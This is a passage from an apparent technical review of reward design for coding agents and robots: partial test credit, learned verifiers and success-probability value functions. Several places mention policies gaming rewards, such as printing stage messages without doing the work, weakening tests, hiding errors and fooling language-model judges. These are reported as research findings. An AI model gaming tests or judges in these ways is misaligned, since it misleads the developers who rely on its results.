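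They ranked each problem's tests by difficulty and split the ranking into equal thirds, labelled easy, medium and hard. If 90% of a problem's tests are easy, many of the tests in the "hard" third may be easy too. VeRPO instead groups tests with similar pass fractions, so a few hard tests can keep a large share of the weight.

Li and colleagues also fixed their difficulty labels in advance, based on three models' results. VeRPO recalculates difficulty from each new group of attempts, so a test loses weight as the policy learns to pass it.

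Finally, they used the weighted score as the whole reward, whereas VeRPO added it to the verdict. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, removing the verdict from the reward lowered the Codeforces score from 40.44% to 37.62%.

The two studies also disagree less than their main results suggest. Li and colleagues gave models one try per problem, and in that setting VeRPO's average gain was only 1.26 points. Most of its advantage appeared when the model could revise its work. Credit for passing some tests may be more useful there because it shows which revision improved the program, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

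### Counting tests up to the first failure

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, report a larger benefit from partial credit in a different form. They run a problem's tests in a fixed order and count the number passed before the first failure, k*. If the problem has K tests, the reward is

(k*/K)².

With ten tests, a program that first fails on the tenth earns 0.9² = 0.81, and one that first fails on the sixth earns 0.5² = 0.25. The order of the tests matters a lot, because a program that fails the first test earns nothing even if it would pass the other nine.

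Squaring is meant to discourage programs that pass only the early tests, but GRPO's normalisation limits its effect. If only one attempt in a group earns any credit, squaring changes nothing, for the same reason that rewards of 0.01 and 1 gave the same advantages earlier. It matters only when a group has three or more different rewards. For rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the middle attempt has an advantage of zero. Squaring changes the rewards to 0, 0.25 and 1, which lowers that advantage to −0.39. The half-correct program is now penalised because another attempt passed, but it could still earn a positive advantage in a group of worse failures.

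Fu and colleagues compared three rewards on a 4-billion-parameter model. Besides new problems, the training data included the model's own earlier programs, which it had to repair or check again. With one try per problem, the results on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems were:

| Training | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| Binary reward | 64.22% | 55.36% |
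| k*/K | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| (k*/K)² | 70.40% | 61.57% |

Most of the gain over the binary reward came from giving partial credit at all. Squaring added about two points.

The binary reward barely improved the model here, which left more room for partial credit to help. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Li and colleagues. Fu and colleagues also used groups of eight attempts instead of 16, which makes groups without a pass more common. Many of their training examples started from a failed program, and they note that successful repairs were rare when the prompt didn't say what had gone wrong. Stopping at the first failure may also help, since a program can't make up for an early mistake by passing many similar tests later. Fu and colleagues didn't test the ordinary pass rate, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

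### Credit for getting the program to run

Some programs fail before any test can measure progress. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs for Kaggle data-science competitions. Each program had to load the data, build and train a model, and save its predictions. The score is a number rather than a pass or fail, but a program that crashes earns no score.

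Yang and colleagues gave credit for each stage that a program reached. Before each program ran, a separate copy of the language model inserted statements that printed messages such as "loaded data". A program that failed completely received −10, and each expected message in the output added 0.1. A program that produced valid predictions received its actual competition score, usually between −1 and 1. Reaching a few more stages therefore always added far less than finishing did.

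The copy that added the print statements didn't learn during training. If the policy had added them itself, it could have earned credit by printing the messages without doing the work. On three example tasks, stage credit made average scores rise faster. Without it, training runs more often failed to produce any valid program.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used a much more generous scale for competition problems. A program earned 0.2 if it was valid Python, 0.4 if it ran without errors and 0.6 if it printed anything. Passing tests could add as much as 0.4 more. Printing "0" would therefore earn 60% of the maximum, a larger share than in the Lua experiment.

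Their evidence is too limited to show whether partial credit helps. They tested each model on 20 problems. The best version wrote valid Python for 60% of them, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning. It passed at least one test on only one problem. Two other versions fell to 15% and 25% valid Python. They did not compare partial credit with a binary reward.

### When is test credit worth adding?

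Test credit is most promising when the binary reward leaves many groups without a pass and a full pass still earns much more than the best failure. VeRPO maintains that difference by adding the verdict separately, and Yang and colleagues maintain it by setting a wide gap between the rewards for failed and finished programs. The credited steps should also be hard to complete without working on the problem, like loading a difficult dataset rather than printing "0". If the binary reward already produces steady improvement, the plain pass rate is unlikely to add much.

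These results may not carry over to fixing bugs in large repositories. Competition problems often have dozens of tests of the requested program, but most tests in a repository may cover features that already worked. Suppose a bug has two fail-to-pass tests and 98 pass-to-pass tests. A patch that changes nothing has a pass rate of 0.98, while a patch that fixes the bug but breaks three of the pass-to-pass tests scores 0.97. A developer would need to score the two sets separately, and even then, two tests for the bug leave little partial progress to measure.

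## How well do learned verifiers judge the work of coding agents?

Learned verifiers can often pick a better patch from several, and adding a verifier's score to the test result has improved training. They are less reliable as a substitute for tests. One verifier, trained on more than 100,000 attempts, still accepted over a third of the failed attempts it was tested on.

### Why judge code without running it?

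Running a repository's tests requires a working copy of the software. For each repository, a developer has to install the right version of every dependency, find the relevant tests, and write scripts to run them and read the results (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Dockerless*). Automated tools can do this for only a limited share of repositories, and many private or older projects have no usable tests.

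Most of the saving is in this preparation. In Zeng and colleagues' training runs, an agent spent about 38 minutes on each attempt, while scoring took at most three minutes with any method.

A learned verifier can also rank patches that all fail the tests, which a pass-or-fail result can't do.

### How SWE-RM scores an attempt

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a verifier for both choosing patches and training agents:

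1. Three language models made more than 400,000 attempts at tasks from four public collections. About 100,000 of these were usable.
2. The team labelled each attempt using the fail-to-pass tests. They dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, since the tests for these might be unfair.
3. A language model with 30 billion parameters read the record of each attempt, including the agent's commands and final patch. It learned to answer YES if the agent had resolved the issue and NO otherwise.
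4. To score a new attempt, the team uses the probabilities of the two answers:

   score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.3, the score is 0.67.

Any mistakes in the tests carry over into the labels. Shum and colleagues mention only the fail-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixed the bug but broke something else could count as a success.

Earlier verifiers learned from far fewer attempts. SWE-Gym (2024) trained its verifier on 2,636 attempts in 11 repositories, using the same YES-or-NO format. R2E-Gym (2025) trained its verifier on 3,321 attempts in 10 repositories and found that combining it with tests improved selection. Both verifiers could read only about 32,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

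### What improves a verifier

Shum and colleagues tested their verifiers on 32 attempts at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. They measured selection (the share of problems solved by the highest-scoring attempt), AUC, and expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between scores and actual pass rates).

More training data helped with all three, up to a point. With fewer than 5,000 examples, selection could get worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single failed attempt with a very high score can be chosen over correct ones. Selection improved up to about 25,000 examples and then levelled off. Calibration improved the most, with ECE falling from 0.481 with 500 examples to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

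The ratio of passes to failures in the training data mainly affected calibration. The table shows results for attempts by two coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Passes to failures | AUC, Flash | Selection, Flash | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 62.0% | 0.080 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 60.8% | 0.132 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 61.0% | 0.235 | 0.371 |
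| 1:4 | 0.789 | 61.6% | 0.185 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 60.2% | 0.349 | 0.541 |

A likely reason is that the verifier learns how common passes are in its training data. At a ratio of 1:8, 11% of the training examples are passes, but Max passes 67% of the time. A verifier whose scores averaged 0.11 would underestimate Max's pass rate by 0.56, close to the measured error of 0.541. The best ratio therefore probably depends on the policy's success rate.

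Mixing attempts from different policies raised AUC. For Flash, AUC was 0.804 with the mixture, 0.785 with Flash's own attempts and 0.778 with attempts by Claude Sonnet 4. The mixture also gave the highest AUC for Max, but selection was slightly worse, at 70.2% versus 71.0% with Max's own attempts.

Selection depended heavily on context length, the amount of text a verifier can read at once. With 32,000 tokens, the verifier could score only 12.5% of Max's attempts, and selection achieved a 67.4% success rate, barely above Max's average. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and the success rate rose to 74.4%.

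When the final SWE-RM chose among 32 attempts at each problem, Flash's success rate rose from 51.6% for a single attempt to 62.0%, and Max's rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. When SWE-Gym's verifier chose, the rates were only 51.2% and 65.4%, slightly worse than choosing at random. Yet its AUC for Flash was 0.776, almost the same as SWE-RM's 0.783. This AUC compares attempts at different problems as well as attempts at the same problem, so a verifier can score well by recognising easy problems, which doesn't help it choose between patches for the same bug.

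### Equal at selection, unequal in training

In an early experiment, Shum and colleagues used two verifiers as rewards for reinforcement learning. The two were almost equally good at selection, but the training results were very different:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B | Lower |
| ECE | About a third of B's | Higher |
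| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passes to failures | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Source of attempts | Several policies | Another policy only |
| Source of tasks | Several collections | One collection |
| Effect as a reward | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |

Selection uses only the highest score, while training uses all of them. Suppose two correct patches score 0.9 and 0.2, and two failed ones score 0.8 and 0.7. Selection picks the correct patch that scored 0.9. But in group-relative training, the advantages are +0.93 and −1.67 for the correct patches and +0.56 and +0.19 for the failed ones, so the update reinforces both failures and strongly discourages one of the correct patches.

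Verifier B made errors of this kind. On eight randomly chosen problems, it often gave low scores to passes and high scores to failures, while Verifier A mostly scored passes higher than failures.

Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both a high AUC and good calibration. Their experiment can't show how much each matters, because verifier B was worse on both. The verifiers also learned from different data, and the paper shows only one training curve for each.

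B's ordering errors probably mattered more than any general tendency to score too high or too low. Group-relative training cancels any uniform shift or scaling of the scores when it computes advantages, but it doesn't correct a wrong order. Calibration can still matter if the verifier is overconfident about some attempts in a group and not others.

The paper also argues mathematically that a perfectly calibrated score gives the same average update as the true verdict. This doesn't follow, because a verifier that gives every attempt the same score can be perfectly calibrated and still provide no training signal.

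### Adding the score to the test result

For their main training runs, Shum and colleagues combined the tests with SWE-RM's score, s:

| Result | Reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved | 1 + s | 1 to 2 |
| Finished but not resolved | s | 0 to 1 |
| Unfinished | s − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

Every success outranks every failure, unless the verifier scores the failure 1 and the success 0, in which case they tie. The learned score ranks the failures against each other.

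This protects the order of attempts but not the order of policies. Suppose one policy always produces a near-miss that scores 0.9. Another sometimes passes, with scores of 0.8 for its passes and 0.2 for its failures. If its pass rate is p, its average reward is

1.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 1.6p.

It earns more than the near-miss policy only if it passes more than 44% of the time. The combined reward therefore still depends on the verifier giving near-misses low scores.

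In practice, the combination worked best. After training with it, a 30-billion-parameter agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems on the first attempt, compared with 51.8% after training on tests alone. The learned score alone produced faster progress at first but weaker results later. The team also tested the agents on four other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
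|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Weaker reward model alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 problems, but the combination also scored highest on the other benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from the lower reward for unfinished attempts, since the paper doesn't say whether the tests-only reward also penalized them. The paper calls the weaker reward model "poorly calibrated", but that model also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

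### Keeping the average reward equal to the pass rate

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller correction that avoids the problem with near-miss policies. After a group of attempts, the policy itself compares pairs of failures and judges which came closer to a fix, using the known correct patch as a guide. The method turns these judgments into a score q between −1 and 1 for each failure. A failure then gets a reward of 0.15q, while a pass gets 1.

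The values of q add up to zero within each group, so the average reward still equals the pass rate, and a policy can't raise its average by producing more convincing failures. For example, if three failures get q values of 1, 0 and −1, their rewards are 0.15, 0 and −0.15.

With a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified to 34.7%, from 32.1% with training on tests alone. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the gain was 1.1 points, about the size of the variation between test runs. Random corrections of the same size didn't reproduce the gains, so the order of the failures apparently mattered.

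*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) limits a learned critic in another way, by using its signal only when it agrees with the test results for the current group. These designs fit what Masud and colleagues advise for fixing issues, which is to use tests as the main reward whenever tests are available and learned signals in a supporting role.

### Checklists for each bug

A single score doesn't explain what is wrong with a patch. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore the repository and write a checklist, or rubric, for each bug. The items cover the location of the change, the requirements in the bug report, signs of cheating such as weakened tests, and likely behaviour when the code runs. Each item has a weight w of 1, 2 or 3. A language model then marks each item as met (1) or not met (0), and the score is

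(sum of w × mark) / (sum of w).

If a patch meets items with weights of 3, 2 and 1 but misses another with a weight of 3, it scores 6/9, or 0.67.

Exploring the repository makes the checklist items more specific. For one bug, a checklist written from the bug report alone required a change to the code that handles relational operators. After the agent explored the repository, its checklist required a particular method in a particular class.

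The judge reads only the bug report, the checklist and the final patch. Earlier work on R2E-Gym found that an agent's written reasoning could sway a verifier, so hiding it removes one way a failed attempt could mislead the judge.

For one model, using a checklist to choose among 16 patches per problem solved 40.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.1% for a prompted patch classifier and 22.6% for random choice. Picking a passing patch whenever there was one would have solved 51.4%. The AUC for predicting test results was 0.886. Passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing ones often scored about 0.4 to 0.5. A developer who used the score directly as a reward would therefore give many failing patches substantial partial credit.

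Sometimes a checklist was stricter than the tests. For example, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because a component called a renderer was missing. One patch returned an empty box whenever this happened. It passed the tests but scored low on its checklist. The team had GPT-5 review cases from 100 problems to see how often the checklists' objections were useful. For patches that had passed the tests, GPT-5 judged 54% of the objections useful, often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% had problems such as requiring an unnecessarily specific fix.

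### How well do the gains carry over?

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, tested several verifiers on newer coding models. This is the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved by the highest-scoring of eight attempts:

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Checklist written before seeing attempts | 62.8% | 65.6% |
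| Checklist written after seeing attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

SWE-RM gained about three points over random choice, compared with eight to ten in its developers' tests on the Qwen3-Coder models. Those tests used 32 attempts per problem, which leaves more room to improve, but Yao and colleagues also suspect the verifier transfers poorly to policies unlike those it learned from.

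Checklists written in advance often couldn't identify a single best patch. At least two patches tied for the highest score on 57% of problems for Nemotron and 89% for Qwen. Writing the checklist after seeing the patches reduced the tie rate to 31% for Qwen but barely changed it for Nemotron.

Unlike Raghavendra and colleagues, Yao and colleagues used their checklists for reinforcement learning, with a 9-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the checklists by comparing earlier attempts that had passed or failed, and the policy then trained on checklist scores for the first 40 steps of each attempt. Its success rate rose from 44.5% to 51.6%, compared with 49.7% for training on tests.

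The checklist scores agreed with the tests on only 60.9% of pairs with different test results. They may still have helped because they gave a signal more often. The tests provided no contrast in 34% of groups, while the checklist judge skipped only 10%. The checklists relied on earlier test results, so the method reduces the need for tests during training but doesn't eliminate it.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team warns that policies may also learn to exploit language-model judges as the policies improve. On web-page tasks, policies could write more code to exploit judges that only read the source. A judge that operated the page in a browser was harder to fool.

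### Verifiers that search the repository

A correct patch can look very different from the developer's fix. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a patch fixed the colour of a Matplotlib label with a short condition, while the developer had introduced a new variable. The patch passed the tests, but DeepSWE's verifier, an improved version of R2E-Gym's, scored it 0.035, while Zeng and colleagues' verifier, Dockerless, scored it 0.996.

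Dockerless works in three steps:

1. It reads the bug report and a known correct patch, then writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it could break.
2. For each question, a separate agent searches the repository and returns an answer with evidence. The agents can read files but don't run the program.
3. The verifier compares the new patch with this evidence and computes a score from the probabilities of a "correct" and an "incorrect" answer.

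Dockerless had an AUC of 0.81 on attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 0.76 for a prompted GPT-5.4, 0.67 for DeepSWE's verifier and 0.61 for SWE-Gym's. It scored 0.78 without any questions, so the searches account for only a small part of its lead over the DeepSWE and SWE-Gym verifiers. Having the known correct patch probably helps a lot, but limits the method to bugs that someone has already fixed.

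Zeng and colleagues then trained the same starting agent with three different rewards:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE's verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Dockerless worked nearly as well as tests as a training reward, although none of the rewards changed the result on SWE-bench Pro by much more than a point. Training with DeepSWE's verifier brought no improvement, but it didn't collapse either, so a weak verifier doesn't always cause the collapse seen with verifier B.

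*SWE-World* (2026) describes another way to gather evidence without running code. Its reward model reads the tests and the patch, writes a simulated test report, and then gives a verdict. This avoids setting up the software but still requires the tests to exist already.

### How many failed patches get through?

AUC doesn't show how many failures a verifier would accept. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, measured this on 43,445 attempts by one coding model, of which 66% had passed their tests. They trained a general reasoning model as a verifier in two stages. It first learned from explanations that GPT-5.5 wrote after comparing successful and failed attempts at the same issue. It then practised giving verdicts, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with the tests and −1 otherwise.

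| Verifier | Correct verdicts | Passes accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 66% | 100% | 0% |
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After learning from explanations | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

Before training, the model accepted all but 51 of 14,704 failures. The final verifier still accepted 36% of them. If the error rates stayed the same and a weaker policy passed 100 of 1,000 attempts, the verifier would accept about 85 passes and 323 failures, so 79% of the accepted patches would be failures.

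Hu and Chong suggest that the remaining failures are hard to recognise because they vary so much and the signs can be subtle. They don't report results for near-misses separately, so the rejection rate for patches that almost work may be lower than the overall 64%. Robometer's overall AUC similarly didn't show its trouble with the wrong drawer.

Some failed patches remove the symptom without fixing the fault. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) describes such patches for crashes in an operating system's kernel, its core software. One kind changes a variable to a valid value when the code should return an error. This stops the crash but also hides the error. On patches for 79 bugs, a language-model judge agreed with manual comparisons to the developers' fixes about 90% of the time, so verifiers can catch some of these cases.

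Accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over to everyday work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained verifiers only on benchmark attempts and tested them on real sessions between developers and coding agents. The verifiers predicted whether a project accepted the change and how much of the agent's code survived in the final version no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48. Both outcomes also depend on what developers want and on their later edits, so a low AUC doesn't necessarily mean that the verifiers misjudged whether the code worked.

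## Can partial credit be learned as the chance of eventual success?

A reward model can learn to score an unfinished attempt by its chance of passing. These scores have helped train and guide language models and robots. But the estimates are often too high, and each applies only to the policy that will finish the attempt.

If h is everything that has happened so far and π is the policy that continues from there, the score is

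V(h) = P(attempt passes | h, π continues).

In reinforcement learning, this is called a value function. A step that takes the attempt from h to h′ earns the change in value, V(h′) − V(h).

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug in a program with ten tests. The numbers are invented:

| Moment | Tests passed | Chance of success | Credit by tests | Credit by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has read the bug report | 2 | 0.30 | – | – |
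| Finds the faulty formula | 2 | 0.55 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Keeps the formula but adds special cases for common inputs | 8 | 0.15 | +0.6 | −0.40 |
| Submits the patch, which fails | 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.6** | **−0.30** |

Adding special cases is risky because, although the program passes six more tests, the agent is now likely to keep adding cases instead of repairing the formula. Yao and colleagues saw similar behaviour in real coding agents, which often recovered from looking in the wrong place but rarely gave up a wrong idea about the cause of a bug.

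He, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* that the credits always add up to the final verdict minus the starting chance, here 0 − 0.30. Every failure from the same start therefore has the same total, as with potential-based shaping. The benefit is in how the total is divided, since finding the formula earns +0.25 even though the attempt later fails.

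### Continuing many times from the same point

The direct way to estimate the chance is to save the attempt at some point, let the policy continue from there many times and count the passes. If 6 of 20 continuations pass, the estimate is 0.30, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10.

The true chance of success could easily be 0.2 or 0.4. An estimated change between two points is noisier, because the estimate at each point is uncertain. If 11 of 20 continuations pass from the next point, the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.55, but that gain of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.15. Measuring a change of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 would take about 1,000 continuations from each point.

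He and colleagues ran into this problem with agents that had to find which files a bug fix should change. They ran eight continuations from each of 190 points across 38 tasks and measured the share of the right files that the agent found. The whole experiment used 1,901 continuations and took 12.7 hours, but the estimates were too noisy to show which step had caused a failure.

Labels that take less compute to produce can be misleading. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method that labels a point 1 if any continuation passes and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of passing is 0.1 and the policy continues from that point eight times, the label is 1 with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A model trained on such labels would learn scores far above the true chance.

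*Orchard* (2026) tells a language model that a coding attempt failed and asks it for the probability of success at each step, without running any continuations. The probability must start between 0.3 and 0.5, drop at the critical mistake and end below 0.2. These numbers may help to locate mistakes, but they don't measure how often an agent would succeed from each step. Hindsight can also distort the search for mistakes. He and colleagues found that language-model judges systematically changed which step they blamed when they could see later steps.

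### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference learning needs only one complete run of each attempt. Suppose a model predicts the chance of success as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 at three points in an attempt that then fails. The simplest training method would move all three predictions towards the result, 0. Temporal-difference learning moves the first towards 0.6, the second towards 0.2 and only the last towards 0.

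The loss, as Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) write it in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, is

Σ (V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₊₁))² + (V(h_T) − y)²,

where the sum covers every point before the last, T, and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. They compute each target, V(hₜ₊₁), with an older copy of the model, which they update from time to time to keep training stable.

Over many attempts, information about the results spreads back to earlier points. A prediction of 0.6 can summarise hundreds of attempts that reached a similar point, so it is often a less noisy target than the result of a single attempt. But if the prediction is wrong, the error also spreads back to earlier points.

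### From mathematics to language agents

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on mathematics problems using reward models that predict how much each step of a solution changes the chance of a correct final answer. They called these reward models process advantage verifiers.

They reward the change in the chance of eventual success because the latest step may have contributed little to a high chance. In one example, a step lowers the chance by 0.05 from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. Ranking by the chance itself keeps the first step and discards the second. When they rewarded the chance itself, as estimated with a strong model, the policies learned to restate the question repeatedly and never solved it. The strong model could still solve the problem after each restatement, so the reward stayed high.

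The chance in question belongs to a separate model, the prover. Standard training already credits steps according to the policy's own chance of success, so adding those changes again would bring no new information. The prover also has to be of suitable strength. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the policy try K times and keep the best answer. If the policy's own chance is Q, the prover's is

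1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ.

Suppose one step leaves the policy with a 0.1 chance of success and another leaves it with 0.3. With K = 4, the prover's chances are 0.34 and 0.76, so the gap doubles from 0.2 to about 0.4. With K = 32, they are 0.97 and nearly 1, so the gap almost disappears. The gap is also small with a very weak prover, because it fails after either step.

Setlur and colleagues added these changes to the reward for a correct answer. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with a reward for the final answer alone, for models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The smaller model matched the accuracy of final-answer training with about a sixth of the training data. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, so a weaker model can help train a stronger one.

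Xi and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that shop online, move through a simple grid world or craft items in a text game. Their reward model learns the chance of success, which they call promise, and how much that chance changes from one step to the next, which they call progress. In their example, an agent has to log in before posting a comment, so opening the login page is a necessary step even though it takes the agent further from the comment box.

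Their model learns by a form of temporal-difference learning. They used it to guide a search in which a 3-billion-parameter agent kept the best eight partial attempts and tried eight next steps from each:

| Reward model | Shopping | Grid world | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Promise and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

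Adding progress helped a lot in two of the three settings. These results show that the scores are useful for choosing steps, but not that a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of eventual success.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores each step without training a reward model, by comparing an agent's policy after reinforcement learning with the reference policy used in that training. These scores were better than trained step-by-step reward models at predicting whether attempts would succeed.

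### The value function behind π\*0.6

Robots add a practical difficulty because nobody can return a half-folded shirt to exactly the same state 20 times. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence instead used one result per attempt to train a robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes.

A person labels each attempt as a success or failure. From these labels, a model learns to predict the negative of the number of steps left until success, with a large negative value for failures. Amin and colleagues scale the predictions for each task to run from −1 to 0, where 0 means successful completion. Like Robometer's progress score, each prediction is a weighted average over bins. This model uses 201 bins.

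This value combines speed with the chance of success. Suppose a task lasts at most 1,000 steps and failures get −1. An attempt that is certain to succeed in 600 more steps has a value of −0.6. One with a 60% chance of succeeding in 200 steps, and otherwise failing, has a value of

0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.52.

The riskier attempt has the higher value because it would finish sooner. A larger penalty for failure would reverse the order.

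The system scores a group of movements by subtracting the time they took from the change in value. Fifty steps that bring success exactly 50 steps closer score zero, while dropping a cup scores a large negative number. The system then labels each movement "positive" or "negative" by comparing the score with a threshold for the task, except that movements from human corrections always count as positive. The policy learns from all the movements and their labels. When the robot is working, the policy receives the "positive" label as an instruction.

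The final policy completed more than twice as many diverse laundry and espresso tasks per hour as the version trained on demonstrations, and failed about half as often. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

Policies trained with two other methods that used the same value function completed far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour, so the gains also depended on how the policy used the values. The main comparisons don't include a policy trained on the same new data without a value function, so the value function's own contribution is hard to measure. In plotted examples, the value drops when the robot makes a mistake, but these examples don't establish how accurate the value function is in general.

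### How accurate are the estimates?

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether an existing reward model's step scores matched actual success rates. They took partial solutions to mathematics problems, had the language model that wrote each one continue it many times, and compared the share of correct answers with the reward model's score. The scores were usually too high, especially for weaker language models and harder problems.

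They then retrained the reward model's final layer on measured success rates. The new version predicts several quantiles, including a cautious estimate that the true chance should exceed about 90% of the time. The table shows the average gap between the score and the actual success rate, using the middle estimate after retraining:

| Language model | Standard problems, before | After | Competition problems, before | After |
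|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The gap of 0.004 is weak evidence that the predictions were accurate, because Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the competition problems. A model that always predicted zero would also have had a tiny error.

Overestimates matter when the score decides how many attempts to make. To have a probability C of at least one correct answer, a model with a success chance of p needs about

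log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts. With p = 0.3 and C = 0.99, that is 13. If the score wrongly gives 0.9, the formula recommends two, and the chance of a correct answer is only 51%. On the standard problems, the original scores recommended about one attempt per problem for Llama-3.2-1B, which solved 23%. The retrained scores recommended about 41 on average, and the model solved 46%, close to the 48% it reached with 64 attempts every time.

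For robots, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues measured accuracy with a sequential Brier score. At a given point t, it is the average over attempts of

(V(hₜ) − y)²,

where lower is better. They prove that the true chance of success gives the lowest possible score at every point. That minimum isn't zero, though. If the true chance is 0.3, even a perfect prediction has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the result is still uncertain.

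They trained the same type of predictor in two ways, either matching every prediction to the final result or using temporal-difference learning. The table shows results on tasks absent from the predictor's training data, with AUC as the measure of ranking:

| Robot policy and setting | Brier, final result | Brier, temporal difference | AUC, final result | AUC, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
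| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0, simulation | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Temporal-difference learning improved the Brier score in five of the six settings, but clearly improved the ranking in only two. With a simpler type of predictor, the differences in Brier score were much smaller. The Franka result also shows how hard it is to predict success on new tasks. Half of the Franka attempts succeeded, so a constant prediction of 0.5 would score 0.25. The predictor trained on final results scored worse than that, and the one trained with temporal-difference learning scored only slightly better.

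### When a different policy continues

A chance of success learned from one policy can be wrong for another. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. If r is the score, q₁ is the true chance for the policy that supplied the training labels and q₂ is the chance for the policy now in use, then

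r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Suppose a reward model trained on the first policy gives a score of 0.85, but that policy would succeed 80% of the time and the second policy 30%. For the second policy, the score is too high by 0.55. Only 0.05 of that is error in estimating the first policy's chance of success. The other 0.50 is the difference between the two policies, which more labels from the first policy can't remove.

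Qiao and colleagues saw this bias on questions that combine images and text. When a weaker model continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average, even for familiar kinds of problem. Their method, BayesianPRM, makes several predictions and gives more weight to those that seem reliable for the current problem. It then shifts weight towards the lower ones by multiplying each weight by

exp(−r/β),

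where a smaller β makes the method more cautious. With equally reliable predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 and β = 0.2, the final score is 0.55 instead of the plain average of 0.70.
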